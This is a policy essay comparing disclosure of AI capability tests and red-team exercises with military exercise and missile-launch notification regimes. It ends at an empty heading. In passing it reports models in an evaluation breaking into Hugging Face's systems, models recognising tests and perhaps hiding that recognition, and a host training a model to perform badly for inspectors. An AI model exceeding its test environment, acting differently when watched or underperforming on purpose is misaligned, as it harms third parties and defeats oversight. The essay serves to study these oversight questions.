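# Reporting and advance notice of AI capability evaluations and red-team exercises

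## What can be reported about a test, to whom and when

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Few outsiders can repeat those tests before the model goes on sale, so governments, competitors and the public depend on what they are told by the company or an outside body it lets in. A report is an account of a completed test, and advance notice is a statement that a test will take place. Armed forces have long used both as confidence-building measures, which make one side's conduct more predictable to the other and so reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Neither practice has a settled form in AI.

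### One test, and what an outsider might learn of it

Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, OpenAI had it attack simulated computer networks in a test called Cyber Range. In each of the test's 15 scenarios, the model receives an attacker's goal, makes a plan, and has to find and combine several weaknesses to reach the goal. OpenAI ran every scenario 16 times and counted it as passed if at least one run succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

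If OpenAI had announced only that it was planning such a test, an outsider would have learned something about the company's intentions but nothing about the model. A report that the test had taken place would have added only that the company checked the model before releasing it.

An account of how the test ran is far more useful than the score alone, because the method determines what the score means. If a scenario counts as passed when any of 16 independent runs succeeds, a model that succeeds in one run out of ten will pass it about 81 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81), and a model that never fails will also pass. So the 80 per cent score measures the share of attacks the model can carry out at least occasionally, and gives almost no idea of how reliably it does so. OpenAI also cautions that the simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring that might interrupt an attack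 on a hardened target, and that they held less clutter than real networks.

A report can also include the test's findings. Irregular, a security company that tested a near-final version of the same model, reported an average success rate of 86 per cent on its own simulated network attacks. On another of its test suites, which requires multi-stage operations under realistic constraints, the model solved none of the tasks. An outsider who heard only one of these results would get a badly skewed picture.

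Last comes the raw record: the logs of each run, with every command the model issued. Its value shows in a small muddle in OpenAI's own document. One scenario defeated GPT-5.3-Codex although an earlier model had solved it. The table of results credits that success to GPT-5.2-Codex, while the text beneath the table credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The overall pass rates fit the table, so the text is probably wrong, but an outsider can only infer this, where the logs would settle it. (OpenAI had also repaired an unintended flaw in the scenario between releases, so the newer model's failure need not mean that it is weaker.)

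### Evaluation, red-team exercise and drill

Cyber Range is a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a red-team exercise, by contrast, as a structured search for flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by a dedicated team that adopts an attacker's outlook. Cyber Range's simulated network could also be used for a red-team exercise, in which people posing as criminals would try to get the finished product, with all its protections in place, to attack the network for them. The result would be evidence about the protections as much as about the model.

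A capability drill tests how people respond to a problem during an evaluation. For example, if an alarm halfway through a run showed the model trying to reach a machine outside the simulation, the drill would test who sees the alarm, who has the authority to stop the run, how long that takes, and who telephones the machine's owner. A company can rehearse this live or around a table, with no model present. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's most capable model, describes monitoring that pages staff who can halt the model's work, and a drill would show whether anyone answers the page.

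Usage is looser than these definitions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) both treat red-teaming as a method of capability evaluation that is slow and requires experts, unlike benchmarks, which put standard questions to every model. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) extends the term to any systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Readers therefore learn very little from a bare statement that a company "red-teamed" its model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions that would clarify such a statement, including what the team examined, which threat it considered, what would have counted as success, and how many of its members came from inside the company.

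Even a well-described red-team exercise can leave open how much the model would have added to an attacker's abilities. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red teams tend to stop as soon as harmful text appears and rarely check what a motivated person could have managed with an ordinary web search. Their reports can establish that a protection failed, but measuring what the model would have added requires a comparison group.

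### Four terms that govern how to read a result

*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, shows how much elicitation can affect a test result. The institute gave Anthropic's model a simulated 32-step attack, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours, and allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and its performance was still improving at the token limit, so failure under a lower limit would have been poor evidence that the model couldn't complete the attack.

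A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government says it will act. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. OpenAI said it was not certain the model had the relevant abilities, but applied the level as a precaution because the model had passed every preliminary test and the company could no longer rule those abilities out.

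*Test awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced this recognition in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports the result in its system card and says the drop could mean either that the model notices tests less often or that it notices them but leaves fewer signs.

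Testing *with safeguards switched off* means removing the filters around a model, or using a version without its trained refusals, to measure what the model itself can do. Anthropic has released one model in both conditions. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has protections that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant protections lifted. A score from the unprotected version indicates what could happen if the protections failed or somebody stole the model, but it overstates what an ordinary customer can get the model to do.

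### Timing, recipient, content and duty

Anyone arranging reports or advance notice of a test has to decide what they contain, who receives them and when, and whether they are mandatory.

OpenAI's reporting on GPT-6 Astra illustrates most of the possible timings. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold, the level above High. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. It released the model and its system card together almost four weeks later. The August post also gave some advance notice by promising that OpenAI would work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" on further tests. It did not give dates, name any agencies or describe the tests, so an outsider could not have checked afterwards whether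 they had gone as planned.

Late reporting does the most harm with open-weight models, because anyone can download them and nobody can recall them. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, calls rigorous reporting especially critical for such models. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it planned to publish the weights within eleven days. In a joint preliminary assessment, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the model's cyber abilities significantly below those of the most recent leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Reports may also follow an accident. In July 2026, models in an OpenAI evaluation exploited the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI (2026) then posted dated updates and announced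 that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, would publish the terms, scope and findings of their inquiry.

How much a report can include often depends on who receives it. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a summary of an internal report on safeguards but withheld details that might help attackers. It also withheld its scenarios for novel biological threats from the public but showed them to selected third parties. More generally, developers can give outside auditors privileged and secure access, and Brundage and colleagues recommend research into how to organise and fund such auditors. This arrangement protects secrets but requires the public to trust the auditor.

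Third parties at risk need to know the particular flaw in their own product. While OpenAI was testing Astra, the model found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in other people's software, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the maintainers. Anthropic went further with Project Glasswing, which let participating technology vendors use Claude Mythos Preview itself to find and fix their flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Rivals can read whatever is made public, and a private exchange of sensitive plans between competitors can raise problems under competition law, as Brundage and colleagues note.

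Reports of benchmark results are usually incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the report lacked at least one basic setting that a reader would need to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the developers had given none of these settings and the outsiders 16.6 per cent. The survey covers benchmarks of every kind, so it does not show that tests for dangerous abilities are reported equally badly, but it suggests that nobody should assume those reports are complete. The paper's framework also has a place for preregistration, in which testers commit to a protocol before they run it. Preregistration is the closest research practice to advance notice, and it makes it harder for testers to change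 the rules unnoticed after they see the scores.

A few words can determine whether a reporting duty is binding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise that if a model reaches a critical capability and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with government where this would help safety. That information "may" include certain items. The developer itself judges whether these conditions are met, and it does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends replacing such discretion with mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, so that governments learn of dangerous models before release. It also recommends protection for employees who speak out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends separate channels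 for openness about testing before release and for reporting harms that emerge in use, because even perfect safety policies will not prevent every bad outcome.

### Reasons for telling outsiders, and against

*STREAM (ChemBio)* makes the broadest case for reporting, arguing that governments and third parties need the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little.

- Preparation: people who run exposed systems can strengthen them before an ability spreads, which is why the AI Security Institute followed its results on Claude Mythos Preview with advice on security updates, access controls and logging.
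- Accountability: a precise claim gives regulators and customers something to hold a developer to, whereas, as Brundage and colleagues argue, outsiders can seldom tell whether a company is living up to a general principle.
- Less fear of hidden programmes: a government that hears nothing about a rival's tests has to guess, and may prepare for a worse programme than the one that exists.

Against these stand four costs.

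- Help to attackers: an account of what a model did, and of how the testers got it to do so, can serve as a set of instructions.
- Lost trade secrets: results and methods may expose commercial information, a worry that Brundage and colleagues call justifiable while warning that it can become an excuse for avoiding scrutiny.
- Encouragement to rivals: published capability data might reveal a company's algorithmic progress and so, in the worst case that *Training Compute Thresholds* considers, intensify competition.
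- Tests spoiled by exposure: Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark built from known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that earlier exposure to such flaws inflated the score, and it built an internal version from flaws that came to light only after the model's knowledge ended.

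## Notice of military exercises and missile launches

An army holding a large exercise does much the same things as one preparing to attack. It moves troops towards a border, brings up fuel and ammunition, and puts its headquarters on a war footing. During the Cold War, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact regularly held such exercises. According to Wolfgang Richter, writing for the OSCE (the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe), each side worried that the other would use an exercise as cover for a surprise attack. A government that mistakes an attack for an exercise loses its chance to prepare. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may mobilise in response to an exercise, and its neighbour may then see that as a threat.

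Confidence-building measures such as advance notice are voluntary and flexible, as Puscas explains in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and states can adopt them alone or together. They don't remove the causes of a conflict, and most let each side keep its weapons. Because they work by correcting mistaken beliefs, they can't dissuade a government from an attack it has already decided on, though they may give its neighbours some warning.

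### Able Archer 83

The usual example of a misread exercise is Able Archer 83, in which NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in November 1983. In the alarming version, told in The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war not once*, the Soviet Union went on high nuclear alert in response, and an American general, Leonard Perroots, may have prevented a war by choosing not to react. The most authoritative support for this account is a once-secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015) obtained the report after a 12-year effort.

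*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) disagrees. Using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, it argues that Project RYaN, the intelligence programme that supposedly triggered Soviet fears of a surprise attack, was far from operational at the time, and that the Pact's observers watched the exercise calmly. *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (Jones, 2017) replies to another sceptic that censors have blacked out many of the Soviet preparations described in the board's report, and that the fullest British intelligence report remains secret.

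The two sides are partly arguing from different evidence. Neither calm observers nor military precautions can establish whether the leadership in Moscow expected an attack. Able Archer shows that informed people can still disagree decades later about how an adversary read an exercise, but it is weak evidence that the world came close to nuclear war. It was also a command-post exercise, which tests headquarters and communications and doesn't require massing divisions. The notice rules then in force were based on troop numbers, and such rules can easily miss a rehearsal of nuclear release.

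### From Helsinki to Vienna

Those rules dated from *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975), which 35 states adopted at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the OSCE's predecessor. Two later agreements tightened them.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size at which notice is due | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
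| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | By voluntary invitation | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops | Compulsory invitation from 13,000 troops, with separate levels for equipment |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country | Up to three a year in each country, plus visits to check declared data |

The Helsinki figures were a compromise. In a cable that the US Department of State (2014) later declassified, an American official recalls a proposal for 60 days' notice and a counter-suggestion that 5 would be adequate. Both superpowers wanted the measures to be voluntary, but the drafters wrote that states "will", rather than "may", announce large manoeuvres. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontier with another European participant, which excluded most of the Soviet Union.

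Richter reports that states gave notice of 72 large manoeuvres between 1975 and 1986, and that observers attended 47 of them under narrow restrictions. States also announced 53 smaller exercises, and observers attended 19 of those. He calls this implementation limited and selective. The counts cover only announced exercises, and measuring compliance would also require the number of large exercises that states did not announce.

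The Stockholm talks opened in 1984, and negotiators spent about eighteen months debating whether to adopt general declarations, as the Soviet side preferred, or concrete measures. The talks progressed only when the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in late summer 1986, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's edition of the *Document of The Stockholm Conference*. The new rules covered all of Europe as far as the Urals.

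They also made a notice much easier to check. Under the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), a state must give the purpose of the exercise, the number of troops, tanks, guns and helicopters, the area, and the dates of each phase. Every other participant may send two observers to the larger exercises, where the host briefs them daily and lets them visit units and talk to commanders. (They may use their own binoculars, if the host approves them.)

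A state that doubts another's compliance can demand an inspection. The host must answer within 24 hours and admit the team within 36. The inspectors then have 48 hours to inspect from the ground, the air or both. The host can close off sensitive sites, but it can't delay the visit by disputing the reasons for it. The document also requires states to exchange a calendar each November of the following year's notifiable activities. They may not hold an activity with more than 40,000 troops unless it is on the calendar, and they must give notice of any with more than 75,000 a year earlier still.

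The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and last reissued in 2011, lowered the thresholds again and now has 57 participating states. It is politically binding, so other states can complain about a violation but can't take it to court. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), a state worried by unusual military activity can also ask for an explanation and, if the answer doesn't satisfy it, call a meeting. The document still deals mainly with ground forces. Ships and aircraft usually count only when they support troops on land or take part in a landing.

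### Missile launches

Missile launches are more ambiguous than exercises and leave much less time to resolve the ambiguity, because a test launch and the first shot of a nuclear war can look alike for several minutes. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, trace the remedy to a 1971 US–Soviet agreement, which required notice of launches that would leave national territory in the direction of the other party. The 1988 Ballistic Missile Launch Agreement dropped the condition about direction and requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area for every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The two sides exchange these notices through permanently staffed centres in Washington and Moscow, and each notice remains valid for four days in case the launch is delayed.

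The agreement has lasted well. Russia says it kept sending notices after February 2023, when it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals. It also notified Washington before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. That launch was a real strike, so the notice was useful for making clear that the missile was not aimed at the United States. New START expired in February 2026. Alberque and colleagues infer that both sides still comply with the notification agreement, since neither has accused the other of stopping. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is thin because most of the compliance record is confidential.

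In 2000 the two countries agreed to two more ambitious schemes. They would set up a joint centre in Moscow, where Americans and Russians would share early-warning data, and extend notice to many more launches. Disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and tax stopped both. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements survive where broad and intrusive ones fail. The launch agreement also had the advantage that a long-range missile launch is a discrete event, which the other side's warning systems will probably detect.

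The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 was meant to make the practice global. Its members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, giving the type, time window, launch area and direction, and to report each year on their programmes. Alberque and colleagues put the membership at 145 states in one passage and 154 in another, presumably because two digits were swapped. The states that have not joined matter more than the total, as they include China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Egypt and Syria. Even the founding members have complied unevenly. Russia suspended its notices in 2008, complaining that the United States was not complying, and the United States began sending its own only in 2010.

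Separate arrangements fill some of these gaps. China and Russia have had a launch notification agreement since 2009, and China notified several countries, including the United States, before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024. India and Pakistan promise each other at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, but neither their agreement nor the Hague Code covers cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace. India didn't use its hotlines to warn Pakistan, and acknowledged the accident two days later at a press conference.

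### What a notice tells a neighbour

Some invented numbers show what a government can infer from a notice. Suppose a neighbour's troops are massing near the border and, before any notice arrives, the government puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent. Suppose states announce 95 per cent of their genuine exercises, and a state preparing an attack falsely announces an exercise 20 per cent of the time.

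Of 2,000 such concentrations, 100 would be attacks and 1,900 exercises. Notices would accompany 1,805 of the exercises and 20 of the attacks, so the chance that a concentration with a notice is an attack would be 20 in 1,825, or about 1 per cent. The other 95 exercises and 80 attacks would have no notice, so the chance for a concentration without one would be 80 in 175, or about 46 per cent.

Notice therefore only lowers a small risk to a smaller one, and a cautious government might behave the same way at either level. Silence multiplies the risk ninefold, but only because nearly all honest states give notice. Even then, more than half of unannounced concentrations are harmless, so the sensible response is to ask for an explanation or an inspection rather than to mobilise.

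The result depends heavily on the two rates of notice.

| Exercises announced | Attacks disguised with a notice | Chance of attack after notice | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 1% | 46% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% | 8% |
| 95% | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, compliance is patchy, so silence is common and raises the risk only from 5 to 8 per cent. In the third row, deception is easy, so nearly every attacker sends a notice and receiving one reassures nobody. In the last row, attackers and honest states give notice equally often, so the government learns nothing from a notice or its absence.

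The observers and inspectors agreed at Stockholm make it riskier for an attacker to send a false notice. The attacker must describe its forces weeks in advance and admit foreign officers, who may see that the description is wrong. Some attackers would still risk it, but probably fewer. The calculation also assumes that the government can see the troops by other means, such as satellites, because a missing notice can't alarm a government that doesn't know the troops have gathered.

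### How states got round the rules

The thresholds gave states a reason to make their exercises look smaller. The Stockholm text counts troops who take part in the same exercise "under a single operational command", so a state that divides 16,000 troops between two commands and reports two exercises of 8,000 stays below even the later limit of 9,000. Western governments suspected Russia and Belarus of something similar in Zapad 2017, for which the two countries declared about 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers.

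Snap exercises test whether troops can respond to a sudden order, which they can't do if the troops learn of the exercise in advance. The Stockholm Document therefore lets a state announce a snap exercise when it begins, instead of giving the usual 42 days' notice. The state need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. The exception is reasonable, but a state acting in bad faith could use it to avoid the waiting period lawfully. Richter points out that the ban on unlisted activities above 40,000 troops still applies to snap exercises.

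Numerous states tried to use the procedure for asking questions during Russia's build-up around Ukraine, in April 2021 and again that December, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia invaded in February 2022. Some of the invading troops crossed from Belarus, where they had officially come for an exercise. Inspection had weakened by then because many states had stopped hosting visits in 2020, citing the pandemic. A better notice system probably would not have changed the outcome, since the troops were already visible and the neighbours mainly lacked a way to act on the warning.

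Before 2014, Russia repeatedly proposed updating the Vienna Document, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended a separate treaty limiting conventional forces. NATO members later became interested, but by then Russia opposed the idea. According to the Arms Control Association's account, last reviewed in February 2023, Russia has withdrawn its proposals and says NATO must give up its policy of containing Russia before any update. OSCE states had nonetheless continued to exchange military data electronically after the invasion. Russian specialists also remained interested in reform. Nine months into the war, the Moscow think tank PIR Center (2022) published recommendations for revising the document.

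### What changes when the exercise is an AI test

Participants in a 2023 workshop proposed adapting confidence-building measures to AI, but AI evaluations lack much of what makes military notice informative. Troops are in plain view, so a government's failure to announce an exercise is alarming. A capability evaluation runs on the same kind of computers as a company's ordinary business, and a rival government could not tell the two apart by satellite. If an AI company says nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is running a dangerous test, a harmless one or none. A test becomes visible to them if it goes wrong, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but by then it is too late for advance notice.

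There is also no agreed unit of size for AI tests. Soldiers and tanks are crude measures of a threat, but two armies can count them in roughly the same way. An AI test might be measured by the computing power it uses, the number of attempts or the ability being tested, and these measures can rank the same tests differently. A long run of school mathematics problems could use more computing power than a short test of whether a model can break into a power station. A company could also get under a threshold based on attempts the way armies got under troop thresholds, by reporting one evaluation of 240 runs as fifteen evaluations of 16.

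Finally, the military rules bind states, but companies run most of the AI tests. A government can promise to announce its army's exercises because it commands the army. To make the same promise about AI tests, it would first have to learn of them from private firms, which may have commercial reasons to keep quiet and no duty to report them unless a law requires it. Reciprocity is also weaker. At Stockholm, each state opened its exercises to inspectors and gained the right to inspect the others', whereas a company that admits a foreign government's inspectors gets no comparable right.

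## Proposals for notice between rival states

In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. Participants from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society feared that states might misjudge each other's AI systems and escalate a crisis that neither side wanted. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) describes the participants' ideas. Some of these, such as crisis hotlines and marks that identify AI-generated content, have little to do with testing. The others would let one state learn how another tests its models and sometimes the results.

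The proceedings leave out cyber attacks because NATO and the United Nations were already developing rules for them. The omission matters more now than in 2023, because the evaluation that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was a test of hacking.

### What the workshop proposed

The most familiar proposal is to publish system cards. A rival can read one without access to the model, and the developer can describe what the model does without disclosing research that would help someone copy it. Shoker and colleagues propose that cards for military systems also explain how people work with the system and how they might come to rely on it too much. That could help outsiders work out, after an accident, whether a machine malfunctioned or a person gave an order. Their example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that a 2021 UN report described as an autonomous weapon in use in Libya. The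 controversy over that description showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell how much of a drone's behaviour its operators direct.

A state that finds a system card too revealing could publish its procedures instead of its results. It might describe its basic tests or the minimum standard a system must meet. It could reveal still less by naming only the officials who approve worrying capabilities, or by defining which capabilities need their approval. Suppose a defence ministry announces that no model able to plan a cyber attack unaided may enter service without the minister's signature. A rival would not learn whether such a model exists, but it would know that if one attacked, the minister had probably approved its use. That would be useful to know in a crisis, though the rival would still have to trust the ministry to follow its own rule.

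Companies could also share the evaluations themselves. Shoker and colleagues suggest pooling sets of dangerous requests, so that developers in different countries can check whether their models refuse them and compare the results. This would help small companies that can't afford a large outside red team. Some of the requests concern weapons, however, and American export rules restrict such technical information. Many companies therefore red-team only with information the rules don't cover. Shoker and colleagues would begin with facts that are public but hard to find. They favor starting soon, because sharing will become riskier if models start to discover new chemical or biological agents.

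In a table-top exercise, officials talk through an imagined accident and learn how the other side would respond. Competing states could start with unofficial ("track 2") meetings. The two hosts suggested in the proceedings are the UN's disarmament research institute and NATO's cyber defence centre. The NATO centre has the experience, since its 2022 Locked Shields exercise drew more than 2,000 specialists from 32 countries, but Russia and China would hardly regard it as neutral.

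### Exaggeration, under-reporting and joint red-teaming

The workshop's participants saw a serious weakness in system cards, because rival states may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their models can do, and outsiders can't easily check. For example, a government might overstate a model's abilities to deter an attack, or understate them to avoid alarming its neighbours. Even an accurate card can be hard to confirm. Cards often describe a model as it was before its safety training, but the public can usually get only the later version, so an outsider who repeats the tests may get different results.

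Shoker and colleagues therefore want joint red-teaming to support the cards. If a visiting team gets the model to do something that its card rules out, both sides can see that the card is wrong. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the card is right. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of a hundred, a team that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and would need about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance. The host could also show its visitors an older model, or one it had trained to perform badly.

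Joint red-teaming also requires the trust it is meant to create. According to the proceedings, states can find it hard to organise even a simulation when trust is low. Participants suggested rewarding cooperative states with access to data and testing facilities, but the proceedings note that the United States and China already have plenty of data, so the offer might not tempt them. Officials also may not know what their own country's companies have built.

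### Notice before training begins

Companies could keep governments informed by telling them about a model before training it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to be open with the public about how they did so, and to share more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They did not specify what information they would share. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes eight items that a company could disclose before a major training run.

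| Information | What it is for | Main reason to withhold some of it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Lets evaluators and cyber-defence agencies plan their work | Competitors could guess the release date |
| Expected computing power | Shows whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Reveals costs and likely performance |
| Description of the training data | Helps predict abilities, for example from the amount of biological sequence data | The data may be valuable or the subject of lawsuits |
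| Expected capability level and closeness to any risk threshold | Gives governments time to prepare | Reveals likely performance |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Shows that the company is looking out for surprises | Might expose weaknesses in security |
| Location, owner, size and energy source of the data centre | Reassures governments that no run is secret | Might help an attacker choose a target |
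| Physical, staff and computer security | Shows where the company needs help against theft or sabotage | Might expose weaknesses in security |
| Who will evaluate and red-team the model, with what resources and for how long | Lets outsiders judge how thorough the testing will be | Little, since system cards often name the evaluators later |

The final item in the proposal comes closest to advance notice of a test. If a company announces that an outside group will have eight weeks with the model, but the group gets only two, anyone can compare the announcement with the system card. Readers could not make that comparison with OpenAI's August announcement about Astra.

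Belfield supports early notice mainly because it gives people time to prepare. States used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post, and governments that are always catching up may overreact. With notice, evaluators could have staff ready when training ends, cyber agencies and police could prepare for misuse, and schools and job centres could plan for changes in education and work.

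This is most convincing for the evaluators, because a date is what they need. A head teacher who knows only that a more powerful model will finish training in June learns little about what to change in the classroom. How useful notice is to most public services depends on the forecast of the model's capabilities, and Belfield accepts that training can produce surprises. Developers can also add abilities after the main training run, through better tools or further training, and notice tied to that run could miss them.

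Belfield also points out that recipients could check the items against one another. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company says it will train for 90 days in a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations per second. If it uses 40 per cent of that capacity, the run will involve about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. If the company declared only a tenth of that, 3 × 10²⁵, a regulator could ask what it was doing with the rest. There might be a good answer, such as serving customers on the same chips. But to mislead the regulator, a company would need several false statements that fitted together, and outsiders can check some details, such as the power supply, by satellite.

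Under this scheme, the company would inform the public and trusted bodies such as its home government. Belfield doesn't propose notifying rival states, which would see only what the company made public. The scheme could still help them indirectly, because a government that knows what its companies are training can make promises about it.

### Joint tests and drills so far

Governments have tested models together, but mainly with their friends. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes examined OpenAI's o1 model before its full release. They looked at its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development, and published a technical report. On a set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best of the earlier models they tested. (Washington has since asked to test new models before Britain does.)

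The same two institutes belonged to an international network that also included Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's pilot exercise in November 2024, for which the network chose Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. The institutes tested the model's general knowledge, ability to work in several languages and tendency to invent answers about a text it had been given. They used two software tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

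The pilot's most useful finding was that small differences in method, including how each institute hosted the model, could change the results, so a rival's score would mean little without details of how the test was run. In a second round, the network gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages and found that the strength of their safeguards varied with the language. A third round, in 2025, tested models that act on a user's behalf for risks involving fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The network published its methods and findings.

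These exercises avoided most of the problems that rivals would face. The institutes could download the models they used in the first two rounds, so no member had to let another into its laboratories. Most of the early questions were about subjects that no government would keep secret. The exercises covered cybersecurity later, when the partners were used to working together.

The nearest thing to a government capability drill was a pair of table-top exercises that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held in 2024. In the first, more than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours rehearsing their response to a security incident involving an AI system. In January 2025, the agency published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. The exercises mainly tested responses to attacks on AI systems, and largely did not cover what a company should do when its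 own model shows a dangerous ability during a test.

The best precedent for a joint test between real adversaries is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other side's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit the wider collaboration with helping to advance arms control agreements. Both governments already knew how to build the bomb, and they were comparing measurement methods they would need for a treaty, whereas a method for measuring AI may itself be worth stealing.

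### Whether tests leak knowledge to a rival

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of safety research in which rivals might cooperate. They consider it riskier to cooperate on evaluations than on verification research or writing common protocols, but they don't conclude that rivals should avoid doing so.

One danger is that an evaluation can itself contain secret information. To test whether a model could help attack a power grid, the testers may need to know where the grid is weak, and a realistic test would reveal those weaknesses to any foreign partner. Tests for biological and chemical weapons raise the same problem.

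Elicitation techniques are also useful outside evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues cite the discovery that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Developers have since built that instruction into some products. An evaluator who shares a better technique with a rival may therefore help the rival improve its models.

A detailed evaluation could also help a state develop a model for designing weapons, by showing whether each new version was an improvement. And a joint exercise may require access to the model or to the computers that run the test, which a hostile partner could tamper with.

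The easiest option is to cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as whether models spread falsehoods or favour one group over another. This removes much of the risk, but also much of the benefit to a worried government. For example, evidence that an American model rarely gives biased answers will not reassure a Chinese general who fears that it can disable his radar.

A better reply is to share less about the dangerous tests. Bucknall and colleagues compare some kinds of verification to the Treaty on Open Skies, which let states fly over one another's territory with sensors whose resolution the parties had agreed in advance. States could similarly agree how much detail to share about AI tests. One state might tell another whether a model had passed a secret set of weapons-related tasks, and describe the type of task and the number of attempts, without disclosing the tasks or prompts. The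 rival would learn roughly how capable the model was without receiving instructions it could follow.

It is difficult to prove that such a summary is true. Bucknall and colleagues discuss audits whose results another party could verify, and early experiments suggest that testers can keep their questions private while running them on someone else's model. These techniques are immature. A state might also worry that its rival had put a hidden weakness into any tool they developed together. Developing the tools in public, with rewards for people who find flaws, would reduce that risk.

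Until the techniques improve, rivals could share test procedures, as the workshop suggested. A common protocol could specify how many attempts a tester should make, or whether to remove the safeguards, without naming any pathogens. It would let each side interpret what the other had published, but would not by itself establish that either had published the truth.

### Whether an announcement speeds up a race

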